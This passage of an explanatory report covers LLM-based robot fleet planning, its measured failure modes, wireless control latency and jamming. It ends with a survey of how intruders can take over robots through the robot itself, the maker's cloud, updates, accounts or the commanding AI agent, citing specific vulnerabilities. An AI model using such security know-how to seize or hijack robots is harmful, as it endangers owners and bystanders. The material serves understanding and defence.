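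The method works because subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column does not change which assignment is best. In the example, it first subtracts the smallest number in each row (2, 3 and 4). It then subtracts 1 from the column for task 2, because 1 is the smallest number left there. The zeros are now at A1, A2, B1 and C3, and the only way to give every robot a different task using zeros is A2, B1, C3. The subtracted numbers add up to 10, which is the total cost of this assignment. Larger tables may need more rounds of subtraction.

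#### When a robot fails

If robot A breaks down and the other times stay the same, two robots remain for three tasks. Leaving B on task 1 and C on task 3 and abandoning task 2 takes the least total time. But if task 2 is compulsory, for example because it involves the person behind the jammed door, B or C must move to it. The total is 12 minutes if B moves and C stays on task 3, compared with 13 if C moves and B stays on task 1, so B should move and leave task 1 until later.

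This comparison assumes that leaving a task halfway takes no time. Suppose instead that B would need 5 minutes to put down its load safely and C would need 3. The total for moving B is now 17 minutes and the total for moving C is 16, so C should go and task 3 waits. Mendoza and colleagues add a similar switching penalty to their assignment program. Without one, robots might keep exchanging tasks to save a few seconds each time.

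Goals other than minimizing the summed cost can also be sensible. In the last example, the compulsory task finishes after 13 minutes whichever robot moves, so a fire service that cares only about the person behind the door has no reason to prefer either robot. *FLEET* gives most weight to when the last task ends.

#### Auctions and harder problems

Other methods let the robots work out their own costs. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980, one program announces a task, others submit bids, and the first awards the task to the best bidder. Auction algorithms for the assignment problem also use prices. In the example, A and B both want task 1. Task 1 saves B five minutes over its next choice but saves A only one, so B outbids A, and A takes task 2. The auction finds the optimal assignment without a central table of costs.

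Gerkey and Matarić published a widely used taxonomy of these problems in 2004. It classifies them by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task needs several robots, and whether the system assigns tasks only for the present or also schedules later ones. The example is the simplest case in all three respects. The Hungarian method can't handle a stretcher that needs two robots, or a timetable of each robot's next five jobs. Exact solutions to such problems can take too long to compute. *FLEET* typically gives its scheduler two minutes, then uses the best plan found. If there is none, it falls back on an auction.

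An optimal assignment can also fail once the robots start to move. *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution* (2025) points out that the Hungarian method and the cheapest-pair method can handle very large fleets but ignore conflicts between the robots' routes. The cheapest-pair method had a low success rate because robots that took nearby tasks blocked other robots. Methods that choose tasks and routes together require too much computation for hundreds of robots.

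### What language models add

All of these methods need someone to supply the tasks and the costs. Engineers can write these down in advance for a warehouse that does the same work every day, but not for the response to a fire or an earthquake, where an LLM is most useful.

In *FLEET*, the LLM receives an instruction and a short profile of each robot. It lists the subtasks with their durations and order, and gives each robot a suitability score f from 0 to 1 for each subtask. A conventional program converts the score into a cost, c = 1/(1 + γf), where γ sets how much suitability counts, and can add travel time. With γ at 1, c is half as large for a perfectly suited robot as for a completely unsuited one. A separate rule excludes robots that lack a required ability. The program then computes the schedule.

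Rivera and colleagues tested teams of two agents on simulated household tasks, such as taking all the glasses to the kitchen and washing them when only one agent can wash. They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the success rates, including those of SMART-LLM, an earlier system in which the LLM assigns the robots itself:

| System | Any order | Different abilities | Fixed order | Average |
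|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and suitability scores | 56% | 67% | 53% | 59% |
| Auction and suitability scores | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Scheduler only | 41% | 27% | 49% | 39% |
| Neither | 32% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| SMART-LLM | 56% | 60% | 56% | 57% |

The suitability scores helped most when the robots had different abilities, raising success from 27% to 67%. The scheduler helped most with tasks that had a fixed order. These results support dividing the work between an LLM and a conventional program, but less firmly than Rivera and colleagues suggest. SMART-LLM came within two percentage points on average and did slightly better on tasks with a fixed order. Even the best system failed at four tasks in ten with only two robots.

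Mendoza and colleagues found a larger advantage for the mixed approach on a longer mission. Their system rescued 98% of the people in the simulation, against 89% for the strongest of the earlier designs, and used about a sixth as much text. One reason was that the LLM decided how many drones should search, while a conventional search program chose where each one flew. When the LLM also had to plan the search routes, the system rescued 93% and needed about twice as many calls. The exact gap is uncertain because the averages come from only five runs and the researchers rebuilt the main features of the earlier designs instead of running the original code.

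LLMs can also assign robots without task-specific training. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) reports a 76% success rate for one such system, compared with 73% and 77% for two programs that had learned by trial and error. The LLM system reached 76% only after the researchers added checks and retries at several stages. With plain prompting, its plans were inconsistent and often failed to run.

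### Where language models fail as fleet planners

An LLM can make several types of error, such as picking a robot that cannot do the job. *IMR-LLM* (2026) tested industrial tasks with several robots and found that success fell as tasks and scenes became more complex, partly because the model assigned operations to robots that could not reach the work.

An AI may also decide that a continuing job is finished. Mendoza and colleagues tested a design in which an LLM assigned all the tasks and reconsidered them mainly when something relevant happened. It rescued 32.5% of the people. The model often took the fast drones off the search to escort people to safety. It repeatedly wrote that no more exploration was necessary because a robot had seen every region once, but new people kept appearing in those regions. In the researchers' own system, telling the orchestrator the age of each observation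 helped prevent this.

Other errors arise in coordinating the robots. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, examined plans for twenty simulated robots. In three of 13 selected runs, the LLM sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling. A format check did not catch the mistake because the plans were correctly formatted. Those three runs still finished their tasks. Two earlier runs had stalled with four of five tasks complete. Both succeeded when the team repeated them after adding a rule that removes the extra robot, but Tuzov and colleagues do not claim that the rule was the reason.

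In another session, an operator asked for a column and the LLM produced one. When the operator repeated the request, the LLM instead lined the robots up side by side, about 4.5 metres across. The robots assembled correctly, but in the wrong shape, and the route planner then found no path for them.

In the same study, the route-planning program falsely reported that all robots had arrived while robot 0 was still at its starting point. A change of plan had removed robot 0 from the list that the program used to check arrivals. Every robot on the new list had arrived, but the operator's original request had not been fulfilled. After each reassignment, an orchestrator therefore has to compare the result with the original mission as well as the latest plan.

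Tuzov and colleagues also tested single plans without running any robots. Five models that ran on a local computer passed between 70.0% and 87.3% of the checks, and the best remote model passed 93.2%. These figures probably overstate reliability because some checks were loose. One confirmed that the right number of robots had separate destinations, but not that the destinations were correct. Forcing a model to fill in a fixed format did not reliably improve its score. It raised one small model's score from 70.0% to 77.7% but cut another's from 87.3% to 19.1%.

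When the jobs are already known, using an LLM to assign them may only add delay. On a mission with five tasks, a script with fixed assignments finished in 204 simulated seconds on average, while the two LLM versions took 252 and 260. The software also differed in other ways between these runs, so the LLM may not have caused all of the delay.

### Company systems and laboratory demonstrations

Humanoid's KinetIQ is the commercial design closest to the claim in the first section. Humanoid writes in *Introducing KinetIQ* that each layer uses the one below it as a set of tools, so the fleet agent's tools are whole robots.

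According to Humanoid, the fleet agent keeps a workflow that resembles a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for robots, jobs and objects. A task can begin when the tokens it needs are in the right places. For example, packing might require an order, a free robot and a full container. The agent never computes one final plan. When a robot fails or an urgent order arrives, the diagram's state changes and the agent reconsiders the assignments. It can arrange for robots to swap places at a workstation. A robot that gets stuck can also request human help through the fleet layer.

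The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026) adds that the agent receives new requests and reassignments from a building's management software and reports problems to it. The article repeats what Humanoid said and includes no independent test.

Humanoid has released a video to support its claims about the fleet agent but no measurements, not even the number of robots one agent has managed. The video shows wheeled and two-legged robots working under one system. However, the company says that its wheeled robots do the industrial work and its two-legged robot is a research platform, so the video does not establish that businesses use both kinds together.

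The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre with many defence projects, has applied similar ideas to real robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Agentic AI for Robot Teams* (2026) announces a presentation on this work, covering an architecture for teams of different robots and the lessons the laboratory has learned. The announcement includes no success rates.

Johns Hopkins APL describes a September 2025 demonstration of MAESTRO, an AI agent it built with Microsoft. A researcher told the agent to search an area and find a cold bag. The agent had to work out that the job needed a thermal camera, choose the robot that had one, move it close enough and read the bag's temperature. The laboratory calls this an initial proof of concept, although one of its managers talks about designs for hundreds or thousands of robots.

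*FLEET* also comes mainly from APL researchers, and it is the part of this work with published measurements. Besides the household simulations, the team ran it on two real four-legged robots. Rivera and colleagues say that the robots kept further apart and waited less between steps than under a decentralised method, but they give no figures. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, August 2026), a set of slides about robots for army medics, still described *FLEET* as "low-TRL" (low technology readiness level). Handelman is one of *FLEET*'s developers, so this description is a more useful guide to its maturity than the demonstrations.

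### One orchestrator or many decision-makers?

A central orchestrator can compare every robot with every task and check the whole plan before anything moves. This check matters in a factory because two robot arms may each have a safe plan and still collide or need the same table at the same moment (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026, *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*).

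In Lim and colleagues' system, a central program converts each safety rule into a form it can test exactly, such as "these two actions never happen together". It then explores every sequence of events that the plan allows. If any sequence breaks a rule, the program returns that sequence to the LLM, which has to revise the plan. Lim and colleagues preferred a central check because each new plan can make robots depend on each other in new ways, and a distributed system would have to translate every shared rule into separate rules for the robots that rule affects. In their approach, an expert still has to confirm that the converted rules match what the factory intended.

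Central control only works while the orchestrator can stay in contact with the robots. Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster may cut off access to large online models, and that short-range radio may require local decision-makers in different parts of a city. Robots that hold auctions among themselves can continue without the orchestrator. But if the network splits into two groups, each group may assign the same task to one of its own members. Tuzov and colleagues also observed duplicate assignments, though for a different reason.

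The experimental evidence leans towards central planning. *FLEET* succeeded in 59% of its tasks and a decentralised system in 28%, but this gap overstates the advantage of central planning because the decentralised system also had no scheduler or suitability scores. The auction version of *FLEET*, which had the scores, reached 50%, and all of its losses came from tasks that required different abilities or a fixed order. A mixture of central and decentralised control seems most practical. In Mendoza and colleagues' best system, the central LLM handled rescues while the searching drones followed their own programme without waiting for it. *Task-Oriented Connectivity for Networked Robotics with Generative AI and Semantic Communications* (Li and Aijaz, 2025) simulated a simpler division for factory inspection. A generative model recommended the number of robots and a search method beforehand,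 and a server then sent each robot to an unchecked device according to distance and availability. The study measured only how much data the robots sent, so its results do not show whether the assignments were good.

### Why robots are not freely interchangeable

Allocation programs rule out a robot for a task by giving that pairing an infinite cost. In the worked example, suppose task 2 is at the top of a staircase and only robot A can climb. If A fails, no other robot can do the task, however many wheeled robots are idle. If C can also climb but B cannot, C has to take over task 2, and the best total becomes 13 minutes instead of 12. Each such restriction leaves the orchestrator fewer ways to recover from a failure.

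Two robots of the same model may have different abilities. *FLEET*'s hardware test used two Spot robots from Boston Dynamics, one with a thermal camera and the other with an ordinary camera and an AI model that could answer questions about its images. A place that needed both kinds of inspection therefore needed both robots.

A substitute may also do the job less well without anyone noticing. In Mendoza and colleagues' simulation, drones cover a wide area quickly but sometimes miscount people or miss them. When a drone misses someone, it reports the area as clear, and the search program becomes less likely to send another robot there. Replacing a ground robot with a drone can therefore save time but make the search more likely to miss someone.

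A robot's software also limits which tasks it can do. Humanoid says that VLAs cannot yet perform arbitrary new tasks without training, so it builds each skill from demonstrations. In a fleet of a hundred robots, only ten may therefore be able to open a door, even if all of them have suitable arms. A general model that controls the arm directly does not need a trained skill for each task, so it could use more of the hundred, but only for jobs that allow enough time to compute each movement.

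## Can a robot be controlled over a wireless network?

A robot can be controlled over a wireless network if its task can tolerate the delay. A good wireless link delays a command by a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to about a tenth of a second, and people already fly drones and operate humanoids over such links. General AI models take seconds to choose each command, so at present the model delays the robot far more than the network does. The network becomes the main problem when too many robots share it or when it fails.

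### Where the delay comes from

Suppose the jammed door in the warehouse suddenly swings towards the wheeled robot. Seven things have to happen before a remote controller can make the robot back away:

1. **Sensing:** the camera captures the door's movement. At 30 frames a second, an event waits 17 ms on average for the next frame.
2. **Encoding:** the robot compresses the image.
3. **Uplink:** the radio and the network behind it carry the image to a server.
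4. **Queueing:** the image waits behind other traffic, and again at the server if the server is busy.
5. **Inference:** the model computes a command.
6. **Downlink:** the network carries the command back.
7. **Actuation:** the motors respond.

*ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these parts by flying a drone over a commercial 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway. On the commercial network, video took 77.5 ms on average to reach the ground station, and a command and its acknowledgement together took 98 ms. The table below adds two inference times to these figures. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 80 ms for the VLA π0.5 on a powerful desktop graphics card, and Berman and colleagues estimate 2.5 to 5 seconds for an LLM without extended reasoning.

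| Part of the delay | VLA on a server | General LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera frame | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Encoding, uplink and queueing | 78 ms | 78 ms |
| Inference | 80 ms | 2,500–5,000 ms |
| Downlink (half the command round trip) | 49 ms | 49 ms |
| Total before the motors respond | 224 ms | about 2,600–5,100 ms |

The totals are rough because the figures come from different systems, but the network accounts for more than half of the VLA's delay and less than 5% of the LLM's. A better network would therefore shorten the VLA's delay a lot but barely change the LLM's.

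If a VLA must respond to every new image, it leaves little time for the network. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose cloud server has to return a command every 100 ms. The VLA uses 70 to 80 ms, which leaves 20 to 30 ms for moving the images and crossing the network. Neither of the drone networks was fast enough for this.

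The table leaves out actuation, which can take longer than everything else. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) reports median delays of 875 ms over Wi-Fi and 931 ms over commercial 5G for a remotely operated vehicle, mostly because its actuators were slow. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), the average round trip was 563 ms because the robot's control program checked for new commands only at intervals. A faster wireless link would not have fixed either problem. Well-designed equipment responds much faster. *Teleopit* (2026), a system for operating a humanoid over Wi-Fi, took 50 to 150 ms from the operator's movement to the first visible response.

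### How fast wireless links are

Recent measurements of the network alone differ widely. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, timed industrial control messages in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were active. *TARMM* (2026) timed round trips between smartphones and a nearby server in a university building. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) tested a Starlink terminal on a drone.

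| Link and setting | Typical delay | Slow messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi 6, office | 3–6 ms | Up to 90 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6, university building | Highly variable | Many above 200 ms |
| Private 5G, office | 15–31 ms | Up to 61 ms |
| Private 5G, drone commands | 68 ms | 5% above 73 ms |
| Commercial 5G, drone commands | 98 ms | 5% above 150 ms |
| Starlink, drone | Under 50 ms | Up to 140 ms |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies timed different things. Mehmood and colleagues also warn against treating their two networks as a controlled comparison. On the commercial network, the drone's data crossed the public internet inside an encrypted tunnel, while on the private network everything stayed on site.

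For a robot, the slowest messages can matter more than the average. Industrial machines often have a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. In a test by Beuster and colleagues, a private 5G link would never have triggered a 70 ms watchdog. Wi-Fi was about five times faster on average but would have triggered it in all five configurations they tried. They sent 10,000 messages per configuration. At one message every 50 ms, that many take just over eight minutes, so a delay that affects only one message in 10,000 could stop a machine about seven times an hour.

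Beuster and colleagues conclude that private 5G may suit safety functions better than Wi-Fi. Their measurements support this for a quiet network, but the team had not yet tested one carrying heavy traffic. On 5G, encryption added less than 4 ms of delay, while a safety protocol that requires a reply to every message raised the delay from 15 to 27 ms.

Wi-Fi performance depends heavily on the building. Both Wi-Fi tests used the same generation of equipment, but in the university building a large share of round trips took more than 200 ms, even though traffic was very light. *TARMM* attributes this mainly to devices waiting for a free channel. On 5G, the base station schedules transmissions, but delay can rise as a device moves from one cell (the area that one base station covers) to another, as a robot crossing a large site often would.

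Delay on public 5G varies just as much. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025) found that people with good coverage and a nearby server could connect in under 30 ms. But on one Indian carrier, more than 70% of users had an average delay above 50 ms.

Starlink reassigns the links between its satellites and users every 15 seconds. Each reassignment interrupts the connection for about 50 ms, according to earlier measurements cited in *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (2026). *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) reports that reassignments happen at the 12th, 27th, 42nd and 57th second of every minute, so a controller could avoid starting a delicate movement then. Longer outages are harder to plan around. The same study found that they became much more frequent from mid-afternoon and peaked at 8 p.m.,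 when internet use is highest.

### Command rate and reaction delay

A robot can receive 50 commands a second and still be reacting to something that happened a quarter of a second ago. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the delay for a robot that uses a 4G connection and a distant cloud server. The robot gets fewer than four commands a second if it waits for each one before sending the next image, and about 50 if it sends images without waiting. Either way, each command arrives 273 ms after the robot sent the image it is based on. By then, a glass may already have slipped from the gripper.

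Like Humanoid's policy, most VLAs send a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, instead of a single command. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), longer chunks make a robot slower to respond to new information, but shorter ones make it more likely to jerk when one chunk does not match the next.

Lu and colleagues worked out how this affects reaction time. Let L be the time from sending an image to receiving the movements, and let I be the interval between images. The robot reacts after L if something happens just before it sends an image, and after L + I if it happens just after. Events occur at random moments, so the average reaction time is L + I/2.

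For π0.5 on the powerful graphics card, L was 80 ms and I was 100 ms, so the robot took 130 ms to react on average and 180 ms at worst. On a cheaper card, the average was 470 ms. An LLM that takes a new observation only after sending its last command has an interval at least as long as its inference time. At 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, it therefore takes at least 3.75 to 7.5 seconds to react on average.

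Lu and colleagues tested this with a robot arm playing table tennis. When the arm paused for each inference, it failed to respond to the ball. It performed best when the model finished computing the first movement of a chunk early and sent it while still computing the rest. For another VLA on the cheaper card, this method cut the average reaction time from 600 to 229 ms.

### Why a falling robot cannot wait for a cloud model

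Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot's joints takes 83 commands a second, which leaves 12 ms for each command. LLMs without extended reasoning produce 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, so they are roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. This estimate is favourable to the models, because a reply usually took 5 to 15 seconds when the input included one or two images, and two of the Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds with a lot of reasoning.

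A robot moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second covers 3.75 to 7.5 metres between commands that arrive 2.5 to 5 seconds apart. In the warehouse, it could walk past the jammed door before receiving the instruction to turn.

Balance is a harder problem because the error grows while the robot waits. A tipping robot behaves roughly like a pencil standing on its point: the further it leans, the faster gravity pulls it over. For small angles, each stretch of time t without correction multiplies the error by e^(t/T), where T = √(l/g), l is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If l is 1 metre, T is about 0.32 seconds. (A robot that starts out motionless falls a little more slowly at first.)

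| Time without correction | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 12 ms, the interval at 83 commands a second | 1.04 |
| 50 ms | 1.17 |
| 98 ms, the average round trip on commercial 5G | 1.36 |
| 500 ms | 4.8 |
| 2.5 seconds, an LLM's fastest interval | about 2,500 |

After 2.5 seconds, a lean of 1 millimetre would in theory have grown to 2.5 metres, so the robot would already have fallen. Smaller robots fall even faster, because T is half as long when the centre of mass is a quarter as high.

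The table also shows that a wireless link does not by itself rule out remote balancing, because a fast program on a nearby server could in principle correct an error that had grown by 36%. But it would have to do so every time, and a single half-second interruption could topple the robot.

Distance also sets a limit, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If each of the 83 commands had to respond to the result of the one before it, the whole loop would have to fit into 12 ms. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the data centre could be at most 1,200 km away, even if the radio and the model took no time. In Jiang and colleagues' calculations, a small VLA on a fast data-centre chip takes 8.4 ms over Wi-Fi 7, the newest generation of Wi-Fi. That leaves 3.6 ms for the fibre, which reduces the maximum distance to 360 km. Their figures assume near-perfect software,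 and they report that a well-optimised real system reached only 73 to 83% of the predicted speed.

### Which tasks can wait

Delay is acceptable in a task if little changes while the robot waits and the robot can wait safely. A robot arm bolted to a table can wait safely, and Berman and colleagues consider LLM control of such an arm already plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing. A delay of several seconds is usually acceptable when inspecting equipment, mapping a building or deciding which robot takes which job, but not when catching an object or driving among people.

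Experiments with human operators show the same difference between tasks. *ExtremControl* (2026) added artificial delay to a system for operating a humanoid. The share of table-tennis balls the robot returned fell from 80% to 20%, while the time it took to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested people steering a catheter over an emulated network. They reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 ms, and equally often with a delay of 300 ms. The sample is small, and the average number of errors per attempt rose from 0.56 to 0.84.

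Operators cope with long delays by moving the robot a little, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving it again. In the robot finishing system with the 563 ms round trip, this worked well enough for recording the robot's positions one at a time, but not for guiding a tool into contact with a surface. LLMs that control a robot directly always have to move and wait like this, and their waits are about ten times as long.

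In simulated reaching tasks, cutting the delay below about 100 ms brings people little benefit, according to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). Good Wi-Fi and 5G can keep the delay below that if the robot's own equipment is fast.

### Dividing control between the robot and the cloud

The usual remedy is to keep balance and collision avoidance on the robot and let the cloud send goals, as in KinetIQ's layers. If the cloud model is late, the robot can still finish its current action chunk, stay upright and stop before it hits something. The LLM can also write a program that runs on the robot, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the LLM before each movement.

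With a good local network, more of a robot's control can run on a separate computer. In *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot in Industrial Subterranean Mines* (2026), a person chose points on a route through a mine, and a server on site steered a drone along them over 5G, using the drone's sensor data to compute its control commands. This worked because the server was close and the mine had its own 5G coverage, which a burning warehouse may not have.

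Researchers have also looked for ways to keep robots working despite delays. In 2020, NYU Tandon's *5G wireless to connect robots on the ground to AI* described a design that runs a computationally demanding controller on a nearby server and a simpler, approximate one on the robot that could tolerate delay and lost connections. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to VLAs. The robot queries a large cloud model only occasionally, and a very small onboard program predicts the movements in between.

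*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) instead trains the on-board controller to combine outdated information from the cloud with the current camera image. The system still succeeded at most tasks with delays of up to 40 control steps, twice the longest delay in its training. It was tested on real robots only in a small pilot.

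Dividing the work between a server and the robot doesn't always save time. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect of running the larger part of a VLA on a server and the part that generates movements on the robot. This was always slower than running everything on the server, because the server had to send the robot intermediate results, which are far larger than a goal or a chunk of movements. Over 5G, that transfer alone would take 258 ms.

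### A thousand robots on one network

If each of 1,000 robots sends 5 Mbit/s of video, the fleet needs 5 Gbit/s. The 5 Mbit/s is an assumption, close to the 5.6 Mbit/s that the drone achieved on commercial 5G. A data centre can easily receive that much data from the fleet, but the radio links near the robots may not be able to carry it. Mobile networks mostly serve people who download more than they upload, while a robot sends video and receives short commands. The drone in the mine, for example, sent 2.1 Mbit/s and received 0.1 Mbit/s.

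Jiang and colleagues assume upload speeds of 80 Mbit/s for 5G and 2 Gbit/s for Wi-Fi 7. At 5 Mbit/s per robot, the 5G link could support 16 robots and the Wi-Fi link 400. A thousand robots would need 63 such 5G links or three Wi-Fi access points running at ideal speed. A fleet across a whole country could be spread over thousands of cells, so the number of robots in one place matters more than the total.

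A network also slows down well before it is full. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a message takes is its transmission time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. Messages therefore take twice as long at 50% of capacity as on an empty network, ten times as long at 90%, and a hundred times as long at 99%. A fleet that needs 5 Gbit/s requires a network with considerably more capacity.

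Computing for the fleet looks more manageable if the models are small. Jiang and colleagues estimate that one B100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, can run a small VLA 314 times a second. At that rate, a thousand robots that each need ten results a second would require 32 chips.

Robots can also send less data. In a simulation by Li and Aijaz, robots reduced each image to 20 numbers before sending it, which cut the total traffic from hundreds of kilobytes to less than 20 kilobytes. But the images were tiny pictures of handwritten digits that stood in for factory equipment, and a real scene would be much harder to compress. Robots can also send only the images that are worth the delay. Stanford HAI describes an algorithm that chooses these images based on the state of the network and how unfamiliar the scene is. In some cases it performed almost two and a half times as well as the methods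 its developers compared it with.

### Coverage gaps, interference and jamming

Walls, metal shelving and distance weaken a radio signal. The fastest 5G bands use very short waves that objects block easily. NYU Tandon notes that such a link can be very fast one moment and unavailable the next. A robot that drives behind a steel rack can lose contact with its controller even though no equipment has failed.

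Interference comes from other equipment that happens to use the same frequencies. Wi-Fi is more exposed to it because anyone can use its frequencies without a licence, while 5G operators usually have theirs to themselves.

Jamming is deliberate interference. A receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with the background noise, and a jammer adds noise on the same frequencies. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the strength of the jamming relative to the signal is

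(jammer's power ÷ transmitter's power) × (transmitter's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a robot is 1 km from its base station and 100 metres from a jammer. The jammer is ten times closer, so it needs only a hundredth of the base station's power for its signal to be equally strong at the robot. A small jammer near the robot can therefore overpower a large transmitter further away.

A jammer near the robot mainly blocks the commands the robot receives. To block the video, the jammer has to overpower the robot's signal at the base station. Losing either the commands or the video breaks the control loop. Encryption does not prevent jamming, because a jammer doesn't need to read or forge any messages.

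Engineers can make jamming harder by switching frequencies rapidly, spreading the signal over a wide band or using directional antennas. A cable avoids the problem but limits where the robot can go. Armies routinely jam drones, but a factory or fire service may never have tested its robots against jamming. The 5G and Wi-Fi results from Beuster and colleagues cover only ordinary office interference. If the link fails for any reason, the robot has to rely on its own software.

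### Are faster chips closing the gap?

Computers that fit inside a robot are largely fast enough to run VLAs. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available VLAs on one such computer, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor. Without special optimisation, one inference took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. Of the 19 configurations tested (one VLA can generate movements in two ways), 10 produced movements as fast as the simulated robot carried them out. Optimised software and less precise numbers inside the model cut the inference time from 318 to 44 ms for π0.5, and from 119 to 46 ms for GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's own model.

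These gains are not yet available to most robots because the fastest software worked with only those two models and only on the Nvidia computer. Xu and colleagues found that one optimisation step altered π0.5's movements and could reverse a command to the gripper.

Battery life is another reason to keep inference off the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites an estimate that on-board inference can shorten a robot's operating time by up to 45%. It also reports that a server reached over Wi-Fi 7 was up to three times as fast as the Jetson Thor, even with the network delay included. Operators of a factory with good coverage may therefore prefer the network even when the robots could run the VLA themselves.

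Progress with VLAs does not carry over directly to general LLMs. Xu and colleagues found that a model's size explained little of the difference in speed, and that the number of steps it had to run in sequence mattered much more. The slowest VLA wrote out its movements as 208 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. General LLMs also write their commands one token at a time, so shrinking one to fit on a robot would not be enough to make it fast.

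Size still slows the largest models. In Jiang and colleagues' calculations, a VLA with 81 billion parameters runs fewer than ten inferences a second even on a B100, and estimates of GPT-6 Astra's size run into the trillions of parameters. To reach 83 commands a second, LLMs would have to double in speed about eight or nine times. Astra shows no sign of having closed that gap. It took two and a half minutes per block and used at most 20 commands, which is at least 7.5 seconds per command, though part of that time was the arm's own slow movement.

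A slow LLM can still be useful if the robot runs a fast policy on board. The LLM then only has to supply the next goal before the robot finishes the current one, and a delay of a few seconds is often short enough for that.

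## How could someone else take control of the robots?

An intruder can take control of a robot through the machine itself, its maker's servers or updates, the operator's account, or the AI agent that gives the orders. Security researchers have broken into robots that anyone can buy, including the Unitree Go2 and G1, two of the models in Anthropic's tests. No takeover of a walking robot outside security research is on record. But a flaw on one maker's server gave a stranger access to thousands of household robots, and a break-in at a fleet's only controller could likewise expose every robot in the fleet.

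### The points of entry

The point of entry largely determines how many robots an intruder can reach:

| Point of entry | What the intruder gains | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Up to full control, including motors, cameras and safety checks | One, or its neighbours too if the attack spreads |
| The maker's cloud service | Whatever the service can see or order | Potentially every connected robot from that maker |
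| The update system | Full control that can outlast a restart | Every robot that installs the update |
| The operator's account | The functions the account offers | Every robot on the account |
| The AI agent | Anything the agent may order | The agent's own robots, or the whole fleet if the agent is the orchestrator |

To attack a robot directly, an intruder usually has to be within Bluetooth range or on the same Wi-Fi network. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, a July 2026 notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three serious flaws in a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could steer it and watch through its cameras without logging in, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The robot also did not cryptographically verify who sent a command, so an intruder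 on the local network could disconnect the real operator, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026). The agency knew of no fix. An override channel over the same connection could also fail during an attack.

An intruder can exploit a flaw in a maker's cloud service from anywhere. In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He found he could also access other people's vacuums, about 7,000 of them according to TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*.

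DJI said it had fixed the flaw, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots were still sending him data, including a journalist's review unit. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that the company later acknowledged a fault in how its servers checked permissions and said it had released two patches, on 8 and 10 February.

Shark's robot vacuums had a similar fault. Each had its own digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the server, but someone who copied the certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher confirmed this with two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he also saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers on the network. Modern Robotics says this doesn't mean anyone hacked 674,000 vacuums. Shark fixed the problem on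 its servers in July 2026.

An intruder with access to the owner's account can do whatever the owner can do in the app, which might mean controlling one vacuum in a household or hundreds of machines in a company. Unitree's older Go1 robot dog had an undocumented remote-access service that let outsiders find robots and watch their cameras. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* adds that they could take full control if the owner had kept the default password. An intruder may not need the owner's account at all. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes how someone near a Unitree robot could silently link it to their own account.

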